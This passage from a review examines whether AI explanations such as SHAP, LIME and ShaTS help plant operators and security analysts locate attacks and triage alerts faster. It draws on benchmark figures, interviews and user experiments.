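| Franco de la Peña and colleagues | ShaTS | Top component, whole attack | 67% |
| Franco de la Peña and colleagues | ShaTS | Top stage, whole attack | 90% |
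| Mishra and colleagues | Kernel SHAP | One of top three | 5.5% |
| Mishra and colleagues | ShaTS | One of top three | 39% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Matched normal periods | One of top three | 54% |
| Narayan and Martin | LIME | One of top three | 60–73% |
| Narayan and Martin | SHAP | One of top three | 64–82% |

The methods have clearly improved since 2024. The best figure here for naming a single component is 67%, from the favourable test. Naming the stage is much easier. For example, in the attack on MV303, ShaTS chose the wrong valve but gave 71% of the total attribution to the right stage.

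### Why the wrong component comes top

Components in a plant are linked, so tampering with one affects others. When staff attacked the valve MV101, ShaTS ranked the tank-level sensor in the same stage highest. In an attack on the pump P101 and two other components, it gave 92% of the total attribution to a neighbouring pump, P102, and 3% to P101. The length of P102's bar shows only how concentrated the attribution is, although a bar that long looks decisive.

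*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are impractical for large water systems because they focus on individual inputs and neglect interactions between sensors and actuators. It proposes factorisation machines, models that also score pairs of inputs. Narayan and Martin likewise found that explanations got worse as they added redundant inputs.

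Control loops then spread the disturbance. Suppose an attacker makes a full tank's level sensor read low. The controller responds correctly to the false reading by continuing to fill the tank, so flows, pumps and later stages all change. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) uses a similar example, in which a false level reading in SWaT's feed tank leads to an overflow. By the time an alert appears, the largest abnormality may be several steps away from the attacked component.

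To exclude the plant's reaction to an attack, Fung and colleagues changed one reading in normal data by two standard deviations and left the others unchanged. For one neural network on SWaT, SHAP and saliency maps scored 2.6 and raw error scored 16.4, where lower is better. In real attacks, raw error scored better than both at the moment of the alert. The attribution methods could trace the model's error to its source as long as no other reading had changed.

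An alert can also come too early or too late for a good explanation. One of the neural networks detected 103 manipulations. It detected 52 of them within the first 50 time steps, when its input window still contained normal data from before the attack, and 41 after at least 100 steps, when other components had had time to react. It detected only ten in between, when most explanation methods did best. Another network took more than 100 seconds to detect a false reading from the analyser AIT504. The analyser's own error was too small to trigger an alert, so the alert came only after other readings had shifted in response.

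When the researchers started the input window exactly when each attack began, LEMNA's average score improved from 0.25 to 0.11 with the first of these networks. Control room operators don't know when an attack began, so this approach suits an investigation afterwards. Leaving out early alerts improved the raw-error score from 0.19 to 0.12. This result is more troubling for response times, because early alerts give operators the most time to act but their explanations are more likely to point to the wrong place.

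Accuracy also depends on the type of attack. Raw error was much better at finding manipulated sensors than manipulated actuators. With ideal timing, SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA were excellent on actuators with a continuous range (0.06 or better) but poor on those with a few fixed states, such as open and closed (0.25–0.33). The poor results on fixed-state actuators matter for plants like SWaT. *SRLR* (2025) describes SWaT's actuators as on/off devices and classes 19 of the 36 attacks as tampering with their values. Small manipulations were also harder to locate than large ones, and LEMNA had more trouble with attacks on several components than with attacks on one.

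Fung and colleagues combined the methods because they have different weaknesses. A weighted average of raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA outperformed each method alone and worked best 25–50 seconds after the alert. An operator with two minutes to close a valve would spend between a fifth and two-fifths of that time waiting for the better explanation.

### When the methods disagree

Different methods can rank the attacked component very differently for the same alert. In an example that Fung and colleagues supply with their software, it ranked third by raw error, ninth by LEMNA and fifteenth by both SHAP and saliency maps. Operators shown all four lists would have no way of knowing which to follow, and if they were shown only one, they would not know that other methods gave different rankings.

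Disagreement between explanation methods is at least a reason for caution, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all explain the same model and can repeat the same mistake. In the attack on MV303, for example, SHAP and ShaTS both placed MV301 in their top three and left out MV303.

### Scores without human subjects

Most plants and security operations centres have no record of the right answers to check explanations against, so researchers often score explanations on properties they can compute. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues did this with real alerts from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology. A neural network sorted the alerts into important and irrelevant, and four methods explained 2,000 of its decisions.

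To score faithfulness, the researchers replaced random groups of inputs with baseline values and measured how closely the change in the model's output correlated with those inputs' attribution, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity is lower when a few inputs receive most of the attribution. The centre's analysts named five inputs that matter in judging an alert, and the researchers counted how many of these each explanation ranked near the top.

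| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change after a small input change (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' five inputs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT is the best choice of the four for this model. The scores help rule out bad methods, such as one whose attributions are barely related to the model's output. But a method can score well on one property and badly on another. Integrated gradients, for example, produced the simplest explanations and the least faithful ones.

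A useless explanation would also do well on some of these scores. A program that named the same single input for every alert would get perfect scores for robustness and simplicity. If it always named the analysts' five inputs, it would get a perfect overlap score, though its explanations would give an analyst no information about the particular alert. A useless explanation is less likely to score well on faithfulness, but an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model's verdict is wrong. Kalakoti and colleagues did not ask analysts to judge alerts with and without the explanations, so their results can't show whether the explanations would help anyone work faster, make fewer mistakes or notice when the model was wrong.

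Mishra and colleagues computed two scores that better reflect what an operator needs. The first is the share of the attribution that goes to the attacked component, or zero if that component is outside the top three. On SWaT, their best version averaged about 0.25 and Kernel SHAP averaged 0.004. The second score combines how soon an attacked component enters the top three with how much of the attack it stays there for. The best result was 0.50 out of 1. These scores penalise an explanation that keeps changing while the operator reads it, but computing them did not involve operators either.

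### How accurate is accurate enough?

A simple rule connects localisation accuracy to response time. Suppose that reading an explanation costs r seconds. A right explanation then saves s seconds of searching, and a wrong one costs m seconds because the operator checks the wrong component first. If a share q of explanations are right, the average saving is

q × s − (1 − q) × m − r.

This is positive only if

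q > (r + m) / (s + m).

If we assume, without experimental data, that r = 20, s = 60 and m = 90, the break-even share is 110/150, or 73%. At the 67% that ShaTS achieved over whole attacks, explanations would slow the operator by an average of 10 seconds per alert. At the 39% that raw error achieved with the best of the neural networks in 2024, they would slow the operator by about 51 seconds.

Faster reading and faster checking would help, as would better localisation. If reading the explanation took 5 seconds instead of 20, the break-even share would fall to 63%, and 67% accuracy would save 5 seconds on average. If reading still took 20 seconds but ruling out a wrong component took 30 seconds instead of 90, the break-even share would be 56%. If reading takes as long as a right explanation saves, even perfect accuracy saves no time overall.

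Naming the stage instead of the component may work better. If stage names were 90% accurate, and reading time and the time lost to a mistake stayed the same, a stage name would have to save only about 32 seconds to make up for that time. The operator would have more searching to do than with a component name, so whether it saves that much depends on the plant's layout.

The rule is hard to apply to a real alert queue because the benchmarks measure q on real attacks or faults, while most alerts are likely to be false alarms, which have no attacked component to find. Explaining a false alarm could still save time, for example by showing that the alert came from a pump under maintenance, or it could send the operator to inspect a healthy valve. The localisation figures above don't cover either outcome.

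Average response time also doesn't show whether operators meet deadlines. Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to find the problem unaided and has 120 seconds to do it. With the assumed numbers, a right explanation cuts the time to 50 seconds and a wrong one raises it to 200. If 90% of explanations are right, the operator saves 25 seconds on average but misses the deadline one time in ten, whereas without explanations the operator would always meet it.

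## What do operators and analysts say they need from an explanation?

People who handle alarms tell researchers that they want to know what kind of problem they have and what to do next, as well as which component was attacked. The localisation benchmarks are based on the assumption that a good explanation names the attacked component. Some of the people who handle alarms also distrust the product before they have seen any explanation.

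### Alarm work in industrial control

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting these systems to learn why plants seldom use AI to detect attacks. Their earlier poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2024), argued that operators need context to diagnose alarms, and that attributions can provide it but are hard to apply to anomaly detection in plants.

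The practitioners' alarm work includes raising alarms when something is abnormal, coordinating the operators' response, and studying past data to improve the alarm rules. Much AI research focuses on detection, but the practitioners often struggled with later steps, including diagnosis. One difficulty is that signs of an attack on a plant can look like normal fluctuation or failing equipment (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025, *Frontline responders*). If a flat tank level triggers an alert, a bar chart that ranks the level sensor first might save the operator some searching, but it wouldn't show whether to call an instrument technician or a security analyst.

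The interviews also revealed that plants collect limited data and that practitioners have little trust in vendors' technology. A better explanation can't solve either problem by itself. An explanation usually comes from the same vendor as the alert, so someone who distrusts the vendor has little reason to be reassured by it. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works. A pilot on the plant's own data seems a sensible way to address distrust, because staff can compare alerts with events they remember, such as last month's pump replacement. But a pilot of a few months will probably include no attacks, so staff would mostly learn how the system handles false alarms and ordinary faults.

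### Operators in a copper mine and a pulp mill

Fourteen Swedish-speaking control-room operators tried out a dashboard that explained forecasts rather than security alerts. Eight worked on flotation, the step in copper mining that separates copper from crushed ore, and six on turning wood into paper pulp. A neural network forecast how much copper the plant would recover or, at the mill, a measure of pulp quality called Kappa. The dashboard showed the forecast, its past precision, the individual sensor readings, and a matrix of feature importance, which is a form of attribution.

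Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, tested the operators using forward simulation. They hid a new forecast under a piece of paper and left the explanations visible. The operator pointed to where the hidden line would go and said how many units it would rise or fall. The idea is that people who understand why a model produces its outputs should be able to predict the next one.

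Only four operators used the explanations to make their prediction, two at each site. The others turned to the sensors they check every day and predicted the process, much as they would on any shift. (Brorsson and colleagues give these results as two of seven at the mill and two of six at the mine, which doesn't match the six and eight who took part, but it is a minority on any count.)

The test is hard to score because an operator who correctly predicts copper recovery from experience will match an accurate model's forecast without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend hiding a balance of correct and incorrect forecasts, since predicting the model differs from predicting the plant only when the model is wrong. They report no response times.

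The interviews help explain why so few operators used the matrix. According to Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, most did not understand it at first glance. Operators who knew less about AI often took an important input to be a cause, so those at the mill were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. A model can often use a measurement's recent value to predict its next one, but this tells an operator nothing about the cause. The mining model also used the day of the month, which the operators never consider in their work. Some operators understood the matrix but disagreed with the model's priorities.

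The matrix helped operators choose which sensors to look at first, but the dashboard made it hard to compare those sensors. Operators normally plot several variables on one chart and look for patterns that suggest a cause. Here they had to find one sensor, remember its value and scroll to the next. All eight mining operators struggled to find the right information during the test, and follow-up questions showed that the dashboard lacked sensors they normally rely on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that feature importance alone was not enough.

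Most participants also misunderstood what the model could do, and this mistake would matter more in an attack. The model could only forecast, but most thought it would adjust the important variables by itself, and a few thought it could change the process directly, for example by adjusting the chemicals in flotation. If operators believed the same of a security alert system, they might wait for it to deal with the attack.

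Operators said that accurate forecasts would increase their trust, as would a display that matched how they already compare variables. They also wanted an easy way to give feedback and see its effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations should feature the variables operators consider essential, even where these differ from the ones the model uses. This might well make the display more familiar, but it would also make the explanation less faithful to the model. During an attack, operators need to see if the detector has reacted to a sensor nobody normally watches, and this kind of explanation could hide that.

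### What security analysts ask for

For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) collected 248 survey responses from people working in security operations centres and interviewed 24 analysts. Many centres divide analysts into tiers. Tier 1 sorts incoming alerts (triage), Tier 2 investigates those that look serious, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers. Nine interviewees worked in Tier 1, eleven in Tier 2 and four in Tier 3, and their median experience was four years. They worked in sectors such as banking, government and IT, so their answers probably apply better to office networks than to plants.

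The survey showed participants pictures of dashboards with attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. Some interviewees also judged sample explanations written by a language model. Most wanted a short summary, the evidence of an attack and a recommended next step. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." They rarely mentioned using detailed attribution charts or uncertainty figures in real time, though some saw a use for them in later investigations.

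Analysts also wanted context that a detector's inputs often lack. One manager found a confidence score of 92% of little use without the logs or past incidents behind it. Others wanted to know how alerts relate to one another. A failed login, a change of user privileges and an outgoing connection may each look minor, but together they could be parts of one attack. However, SHAP and LIME, as normally used, explain each alert separately.

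In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov got a different answer about technical detail. They interviewed ten people in Norway who worked in or supported a security operations centre, most of whom had a master's degree. Each saw a conventional alert for a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for ways in. A simple hand-written rule triggered the alert if one address sent more than 50 packets of a certain kind in a second. The participants also saw a similar alert from a neural network, first without an explanation and then with the three inputs that LIME or SHAP scored highest.

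Many analysts wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME could show them, including how it worked in general, although the researchers had expected them to want the machine learning hidden. The contrast with Rastogi and colleagues' analysts may come from the setting. Analysts discussing a new kind of detector in an interview have time to be curious about it, while those imagining a busy shift mostly want to get through the queue.

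The ten also said that a good alert is one they can act on. It should make clear which machines are internal, where the sensor sits in the network, how often this rule or model has been right before, and what colleagues concluded the last time. Most of this is not an explanation of the model, and a centre could add much of it to its alerts without using SHAP or LIME.

### Less accurate but relevant

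Rastogi and colleagues report that participants would consistently accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. They don't say how many participants agreed, and they did not test this by showing people correct and incorrect output. In the clearest example from the interviews, one analyst estimated that extra information with "60%" accuracy would save time almost 60% of the time, and expected to learn from experience when it was wrong.

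That estimate leaves out the cost of the other 40%. Take the times assumed earlier for the localisation rule: 20 seconds to read an explanation, 60 saved when it is right and 90 lost when it is wrong. At 60% accuracy, the average result is

0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 90 − 20 = −20 seconds,

so the analyst would lose 20 seconds per alert. The bargain looks better if a wrong explanation is easy to spot, but relevance doesn't make it so. A wrong explanation that names a plausible server and cites a real past incident may take longer to rule out than an obviously silly one. Learning from experience is also slow when an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may never hear about the mistake.

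### Detail by role and urgency

Since analysts want different things, Rastogi and colleagues propose a design called CORTEX that adjusts the explanation to the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the stage of the investigation. In their example, a finance employee receives a malicious email. Tier 1 analysts see a label, a threat score of 91 out of 100, a two-sentence summary and an instruction to isolate the device. Tier 2 analysts also get a timeline showing that the email arrived at 08:32, the employee opened it at 08:34 and a macro ran at 08:35. Tier 3 analysts can see the attributions and details of the model. Urgent alerts get shorter explanations, with more detail on request.

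This fits what the analysts asked for, and it would cut reading time when time is short. But the least experienced people see an instruction and the least evidence, so they have little on the screen to help them notice when an alert is wrong. Tier 1's view is also largely decision support, so if CORTEX made triage faster, the instruction might be the cause rather than the explanation.

Rastogi and colleagues give figures for such a gain. In a simulation, analysts triaged ten alerts with basic explanations and with CORTEX. Average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert, and scores on a workload questionnaire fell by 18%. But Rastogi and colleagues report these figures in a short box among the recommendations, without saying how many people took part, how people or alerts were assigned to the two versions, or how many alerts the analysts judged correctly. They also report no statistical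 test. They may well have run a pilot, since the box quotes a participant, but the result is too poorly documented to count as evidence that CORTEX speeds up triage.

The evidence for an ideal amount of detail is also weak. Rastogi and colleagues argue that trust rises as explanations become more complex, then falls when they become overwhelming. They based this on interview remarks, which they matched to levels of complexity and trust. In the 20 scores they published, average trust only rises, from 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The unpublished scores might show the fall, and some analysts did complain of long explanations. Still, three of the six remarks in the high-complexity group praise recommended actions, so the high scores partly reflect a liking for recommendations.

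### Experts who rated a detector

Two smaller studies asked specialists to rate a detector after seeing its explanations. In one, *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh recruited three academics, three machine-learning engineers, two contributors to the programming forum Stack Overflow and one security engineer. Six of the nine said that the LIME explanations led them to trust the model, and five considered it reliable. The statement about reliability included the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A well-informed rater should have disagreed with that statement, because the detector was about 99% accurate on its test data and so was sometimes wrong.

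In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026) gave 15 cybersecurity specialists in Bangladesh a case study and a questionnaire about a detector with SHAP explanations. Answers to the trust questions were highly consistent, which suggests the questionnaire was reliable but doesn't show that the trust was deserved. Ayan and colleagues plan to also measure behaviour in later work.

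Neither study had a comparison group that saw the same detector without explanations, so the raters may have liked the detector for its accuracy, and the explanations may have added nothing. The findings also may not apply to control rooms, because none of these 24 people was recruited as an operator.

### Where operators and analysts differ

| | Operators | Security analysts |
|---|---|---|
| How they judge an alert or forecast | Compare trends from several sensors and look for a cause | Compare it with other alerts, past incidents and reports of known attacks |
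| Context they found missing | Sensors they normally use | What the organisation owns and what is normal there |
| Trouble with attributions | Mistook importance for cause, or disagreed with the ranking | Gave them low priority during triage, or wanted to know more about the model |
| Feedback | Wanted to see its effect on the model | Wanted a quick way to mark explanations as helpful or wrong |

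Operators and analysts both reason from relationships between pieces of data, which separate bars don't show. An operator wants to see the tank level next to the inflow, and an analyst wants to see the login next to the outgoing connection. For both, a display that puts related data side by side may be more useful than a more faithful set of bars.

The tiers designed for analysts don't quite fit a control room. During an alarm, an operator has as little time as a Tier 1 analyst, or less, but knows the process better than anyone in the security operations centre. A short message that leaves out the machine learning and shows the two or three conflicting readings would therefore probably suit an operator better than one that gives a simplified description of the process, though no study here tested such a message on security alerts. The recommended action also has to differ, since "isolate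 device" can be dangerous advice in a running plant.

### Preferences and speed

Eriksson and Grov's participants did not think either kind of alert was faster to analyze, but one of them said SHAP and LIME were "speeding up my work" by showing which values to check first. Both impressions could be right, because an explanation may help one person and not another, but nobody timed the analysis.

People can also misjudge an average even when they remember their own work accurately. Suppose explanations save an analyst 20 seconds on each of 90 alerts and add five minutes to each of another ten. The analyst could truthfully say that they helped nine times out of ten. But they saved 1,800 seconds and added 3,000, so they made the analyst 12 seconds slower per alert on average.

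Interviews also remove time pressure. Someone looking at a sample dashboard has no queue of alerts and no process drifting towards a trip, so extra detail seems to have no downside. The people who agree to take part may also be unusually interested in the subject. Rastogi and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, and they acknowledge that this may favour people with many professional contacts. Only a timed trial that also checks accuracy can show whether the explanations people prefer help them respond faster, and whether they still notice wrong alerts.

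Timing alone would miss some of what the interviews found. Measuring response times could have shown that the mining operators were slow to make a prediction, but interviewers had to ask a series of questions to learn that the operators' usual sensors weren't on the screen.

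## Do explanations make people judge security alerts faster or better?

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to give everyone the same alerts, data and AI verdict, and vary only whether they see a reason for the verdict. Eriksson and Grov, who interviewed analysts about SHAP and LIME, noted a lack of studies on how much such explanations help. Several experiments now exist, and their results range from no effect on accuracy to an 83% cut in time. The results differ partly because the experiments compared different things, and the largest time savings come from experiments that didn't isolate the explanation or can't be checked.

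### With and without a reason

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) isolated the effect of explanations well in an early test, though its alerts were unrelated to security. The study tested 159 people in two experiments. In the first, 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course judged whether a model had correctly flagged people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They always saw five facts about the person, along with the model's confidence. They saw each of ten cases twice, first without SHAP values and then with them.

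The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them. A difference that small could be due to chance, but a study with too few participants can also miss a real effect. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which can rule out differences larger than a chosen size. It ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. The design favoured the explanations, since students got a second look at each case when the SHAP values appeared. In a separate set of cases, SHAP values made no meaningful difference to the mental effort students reported.

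The second experiment used predictions about whether school pupils would pass mathematics, based on 13 facts about each pupil. The 57 participants were mostly graduate and PhD students. Each saw some cases with SHAP values and others without, and these cases were swapped between two groups. Accuracy with and without SHAP values again did not differ significantly, but the estimate of the difference was very imprecise. For explanations that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuition, the 95% interval ranged from half the odds of a correct answer to more than double. Weerts and colleagues timed this experiment, but the times did not meet the assumptions of their statistical test, so they drew no conclusion about speed.

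The SHAP values did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. So an explanation can direct attention without improving the decision. In the first experiment's written reflections, students relied most on the facts, then on the model's confidence score, which both versions of the screen displayed.

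Results from tasks with 5 or 13 inputs may not apply to a plant. Weerts and colleagues had expected SHAP to save time only when there were too many inputs to hold in mind. Anyone can read five facts without help, so ranking them saves little work, but a detector for a water plant may monitor 51 sensors and actuators.

A more recent experiment, *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who had to decide whether to block internet domains as malicious. Each participant worked under only one condition. Explanations did not improve performance or make the task feel more demanding. Participants trusted the AI less after working with its explanations. Their comments suggested that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing where the AI drew the line may have made the decision more ambiguous.

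Experts were right to lose trust in the AI if the explanations exposed weak reasoning. But in that case they should also have caught more of its mistakes, and there is no sign that they did, since their performance did not improve.

### Fewer inputs to read

The best-documented time saving comes from an assistant that chooses which data to show. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used a public dataset of recorded network traffic with 83 inputs per alert, which they sorted into groups such as packet counts, timing and payload size. Software agents learned by trial and error which groups to request before classifying an alert, and the assistant learned to imitate these agents. Its training did not include any human analyst's choices.

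Thirteen people then used it, only one of whom had ever worked with an intrusion detection system. They sorted alerts into six classes, four of them attacks and two harmless kinds of traffic. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions:

- In the baseline, they saw all the inputs.
- With one-time help, they saw only the inputs that ContextBuddy had selected.
- With iterative help, they could also change its selection and switch back to the full set.

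| | Baseline | One-time help | Iterative help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per alert (± standard deviation) | 187 ± 120 s | 142 ± 108 s | 183 ± 116 s |
| Correct | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Trust in the explanations (1–7) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

One-time help cut the average time by 24% and raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.014 for time and 0.008 for accuracy). Iterative help saved four seconds and did not change accuracy.

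Singh and colleagues never state outright that the baseline included explanations, but their results make it very likely. Baseline participants rated their trust in the AI's explanations, which they could hardly have done without seeing any. They also rated how much they had used the explanations at 4.06 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.19 with one-time help. In the description of the dashboard, only the panel for changing the selection is limited to the iterative condition, not the SHAP charts. If the baseline did include explanations, the experiment compared explanations of all the inputs with explanations of a selection, and the gain came from the selection rather than from adding explanations.

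This fits the null result from Weerts and colleagues. Software may help people when it removes most of what they would have to read, but not when it adds a chart to a page they can already take in. An attribution that cut the number of sensors an operator checks from 51 to three might save time in the same way. But it could also leave out the sensor that matters, so localisation accuracy is important.

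The size of ContextBuddy's gain is less certain than its direction. Thirteen people judged four alerts each in each condition, and they got 34 of 52 right in the baseline and 45 with one-time help. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from false alarms, where the score rose from 0 out of 13 to 7 out of 13. Those seven answers came from only two alerts, one in each set. For both, the classifier gave similar probabilities to an attack and to harmless "background" traffic, 39% and 38% in one case. Since "benign" was a separate class, anyone who called background traffic benign presumably got no credit, although that mistake would have done a security team no harm.

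The mix of alerts also differed from a real queue. In half of the cases the classifier had predicted harmless traffic, so a working detector would not have raised an alert.

The comparison between the baseline and one-time help was otherwise careful. About half the participants started with each, and the researchers swapped the sets of alerts between them. The iterative condition always came last and used a third set, so its poor result could come from tiredness, harder alerts, or the extra choices. In discussions afterwards, participants described the iterative condition as having two versions of ContextBuddy, which sometimes pointed to different answers. On attacks the classifier missed, participants were right 8 times out of 13 in the iterative condition, compared with 12 out of 13 with one-time help.

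If working analysts also saved 45 seconds per alert, new alerts could wait far less time on busy days. An analyst who receives 20 alerts an hour and spends 187 seconds on each can handle only about 19 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, six alerts are waiting, and a new one waits nearly 19 minutes. At 142 seconds each, the analyst can handle 25 an hour and keeps up. This benefit would be small on a quiet day, when alerts rarely have to wait.

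A trial with 148 people, in which the assistant's vendor was involved, tested an AI assistant that does part of the investigation rather than selecting data. The trial provides evidence about AI assistance, but not about the effect of explanations. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group that uses the same assistant with its explanations switched off. An independent repeat would also be useful because the vendor has a stake in the result.

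### From 47 seconds to 8

A much larger time saving comes from ExTriage, a system that classifies network alerts, explains them with SHAP and adds a counterfactual sentence. *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (Poinkar and Kazi, 2026) reports a test with 24 professional analysts from three organisations. Each analyst handled 30 alerts in each of three conditions. They averaged 47.3 seconds per alert with only the classifier's label, 15.4 seconds with SHAP as well, and 8.2 seconds with SHAP and a counterfactual. Adding the counterfactual also raised accuracy by 7.3%.

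As described, this design would isolate the effect of the explanation, because analysts had the label in every condition. But the paper's main results table lists the 47-second figure under "Analyst-Only Baseline", which suggests that those analysts had no AI help. If so, the drop to 8.2 seconds combines the effects of the classifier and its explanations. The full system also ranks alerts by urgency, and the paper doesn't report whether analysts had that ranking in any condition.

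Poinkar and Kazi don't mention having different analysts start with different conditions, which is how researchers usually keep practice from skewing the results. Analysts get faster as they learn a new screen, so if everyone started with labels only and finished with the full system, practice alone would produce a steady fall in time. Poinkar and Kazi also don't say whether the three conditions used different alerts. If the same 30 were used each time, analysts could have remembered their answers.

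It is also hard to see how analysts could finish in the shortest time, 8.2 seconds, which is enough to read about 33 words at an ordinary speed. They would have had to look at the alert, the SHAP chart and the counterfactual, and then decide. The software's median delay was 3.8 seconds, so if the 8.2 seconds include it, analysts had only 4.4 seconds. Poinkar and Kazi call the result counterintuitive and suggest that counterfactuals help analysts settle ambiguous alerts. Analysts might also have stopped checking and accepted the label. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how often analysts accepted a wrong label, which the paper doesn't report.

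Readers can't check much of this for themselves. The paper gives no standard deviations or ranges for the times and no link to the data. It reports one overall test of the differences between conditions without naming the outcome tested. Other figures in the paper don't fit together:

- It gives 94.3% as the share of alerts explained in under ten seconds, and later as the share explained in under five.
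- It estimates that a centre with 5,000 alerts a day would have 600 fewer false positives and save about 30 analyst-hours. That works out at three minutes per alert, but at the paper's own 47 seconds the saving would be just under eight hours.
- It compares its reduction in false positives with an earlier result by "Veerasamy et al.", but the numbered reference is to a paper by other people about companies adopting generative AI.

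Explanations may still have saved time. However, a fall of 83% is far larger than anything in the better-documented experiments, and the paper doesn't give the details needed to support it.

### Comparing styles of explanation

Some explanations may work better than others, and an experiment can test this without a no-explanation condition. Rajhans (2026), a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four styles of explanation in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. They received an AI recommendation for each simulated alert and classified the alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

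The first style was a confidence display with bars and shading. The second was a rationale of two or three sentences written by a language model. The third was a counterfactual, sometimes with sliders that let people change an input and see how the verdict changed. The fourth was a hybrid that showed a confidence bar and let people open a rationale underneath. Each participant used all four styles, with four alerts in each, and the order rotated between participants so that practice would not favour one style.

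| Style | Correct | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The fastest style was therefore not the most accurate. Over 100 alerts, the hybrid would take four minutes longer than the written rationale and give 11 more correct decisions, or about 22 seconds per additional correct decision. For most security teams that would be worth the extra time, but an operator with only seconds to act might prefer a faster style.

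The comparison between the confidence display and the hybrid comes closest to isolating the effect of giving a reason. Both showed the AI's confidence, but only the hybrid also gave a reason. People using the hybrid were right 17 percentage points more often and took 0.7 seconds longer. Based on these figures, explanations make people judge alerts more accurately but not faster.

The accuracy statistics are hard to reconcile with the design, however. Each person judged only four alerts per style, so one answer moved that person's score by 25 percentage points, and chance alone should have scattered the scores widely. With that much scatter, the averages in the table should give an F statistic (which compares the differences between styles with the leftover variation) of about 3, but Rajhans reports 18.42. This could happen if nearly everyone got the same alerts right and the same alerts wrong,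 but the paper doesn't show that they did. Rajhans also doesn't report the spread of the times or how often the AI's recommendation was wrong. Rajhans calls the study's design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

The paper's "trust calibration" is a questionnaire score, so it measures trust, not reliance. Trust and accuracy rose together in this study, but with ContextBuddy, accuracy rose while average trust fell slightly.

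Counterfactuals had opposite effects on speed in the two experiments that used them. In Rajhans's study they were the slowest style, and people spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting them, nearly as long as the 8.2 seconds ExTriage's analysts reportedly needed for the whole decision. Sliders take longer to use than a single sentence takes to read, which could explain some of the gap. But until someone repeats the ExTriage test with a balanced order, designers should expect counterfactuals to add reading time.

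### Right decisions, wrong reasons

All these experiments score the decision, but analysts can get it right without understanding the alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from their own systems. The analysts had to decide whether the alarm in each case was true or false and write down why. They had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but no AI. The centre monitors industrial equipment as well as office computers.

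The analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 judgements (83%). They explained 57 of those correct decisions, but gave the right reason for only 22 (39%). One case involved network traffic from software developers, which a firewall rule allowed. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could say why. A scheduled scan for security weaknesses was much easier. All 12 analysts judged it correctly, and eight gave the right reason, which they could find by looking up the scanner in the centre's equipment list.

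The 83% is less impressive than it looks because Moosmann and colleagues classed four of the six cases as false alarms. An analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67% without reading the logs. Some participants said they had gone by what felt normal, and one wrote, "action was prevented, it is OK". Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations.

Some analysts may have understood more than they managed to write in about five minutes per case. The scoring also relied on the judgement of three researchers, who rated the explanations separately and agreed on 82% of the ratings before settling the rest. Because the study covers one centre and six cases, the 39% is not a general rate for analysts.

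Even so, the gap matters when an analyst has to phone a control room. An operator who is told only that "it looks suspicious" doesn't know which machine to distrust. If an AI explanation helped more analysts give the right reason but didn't change their decisions, an experiment that scored only decisions would show no effect, even though operators would be better informed.

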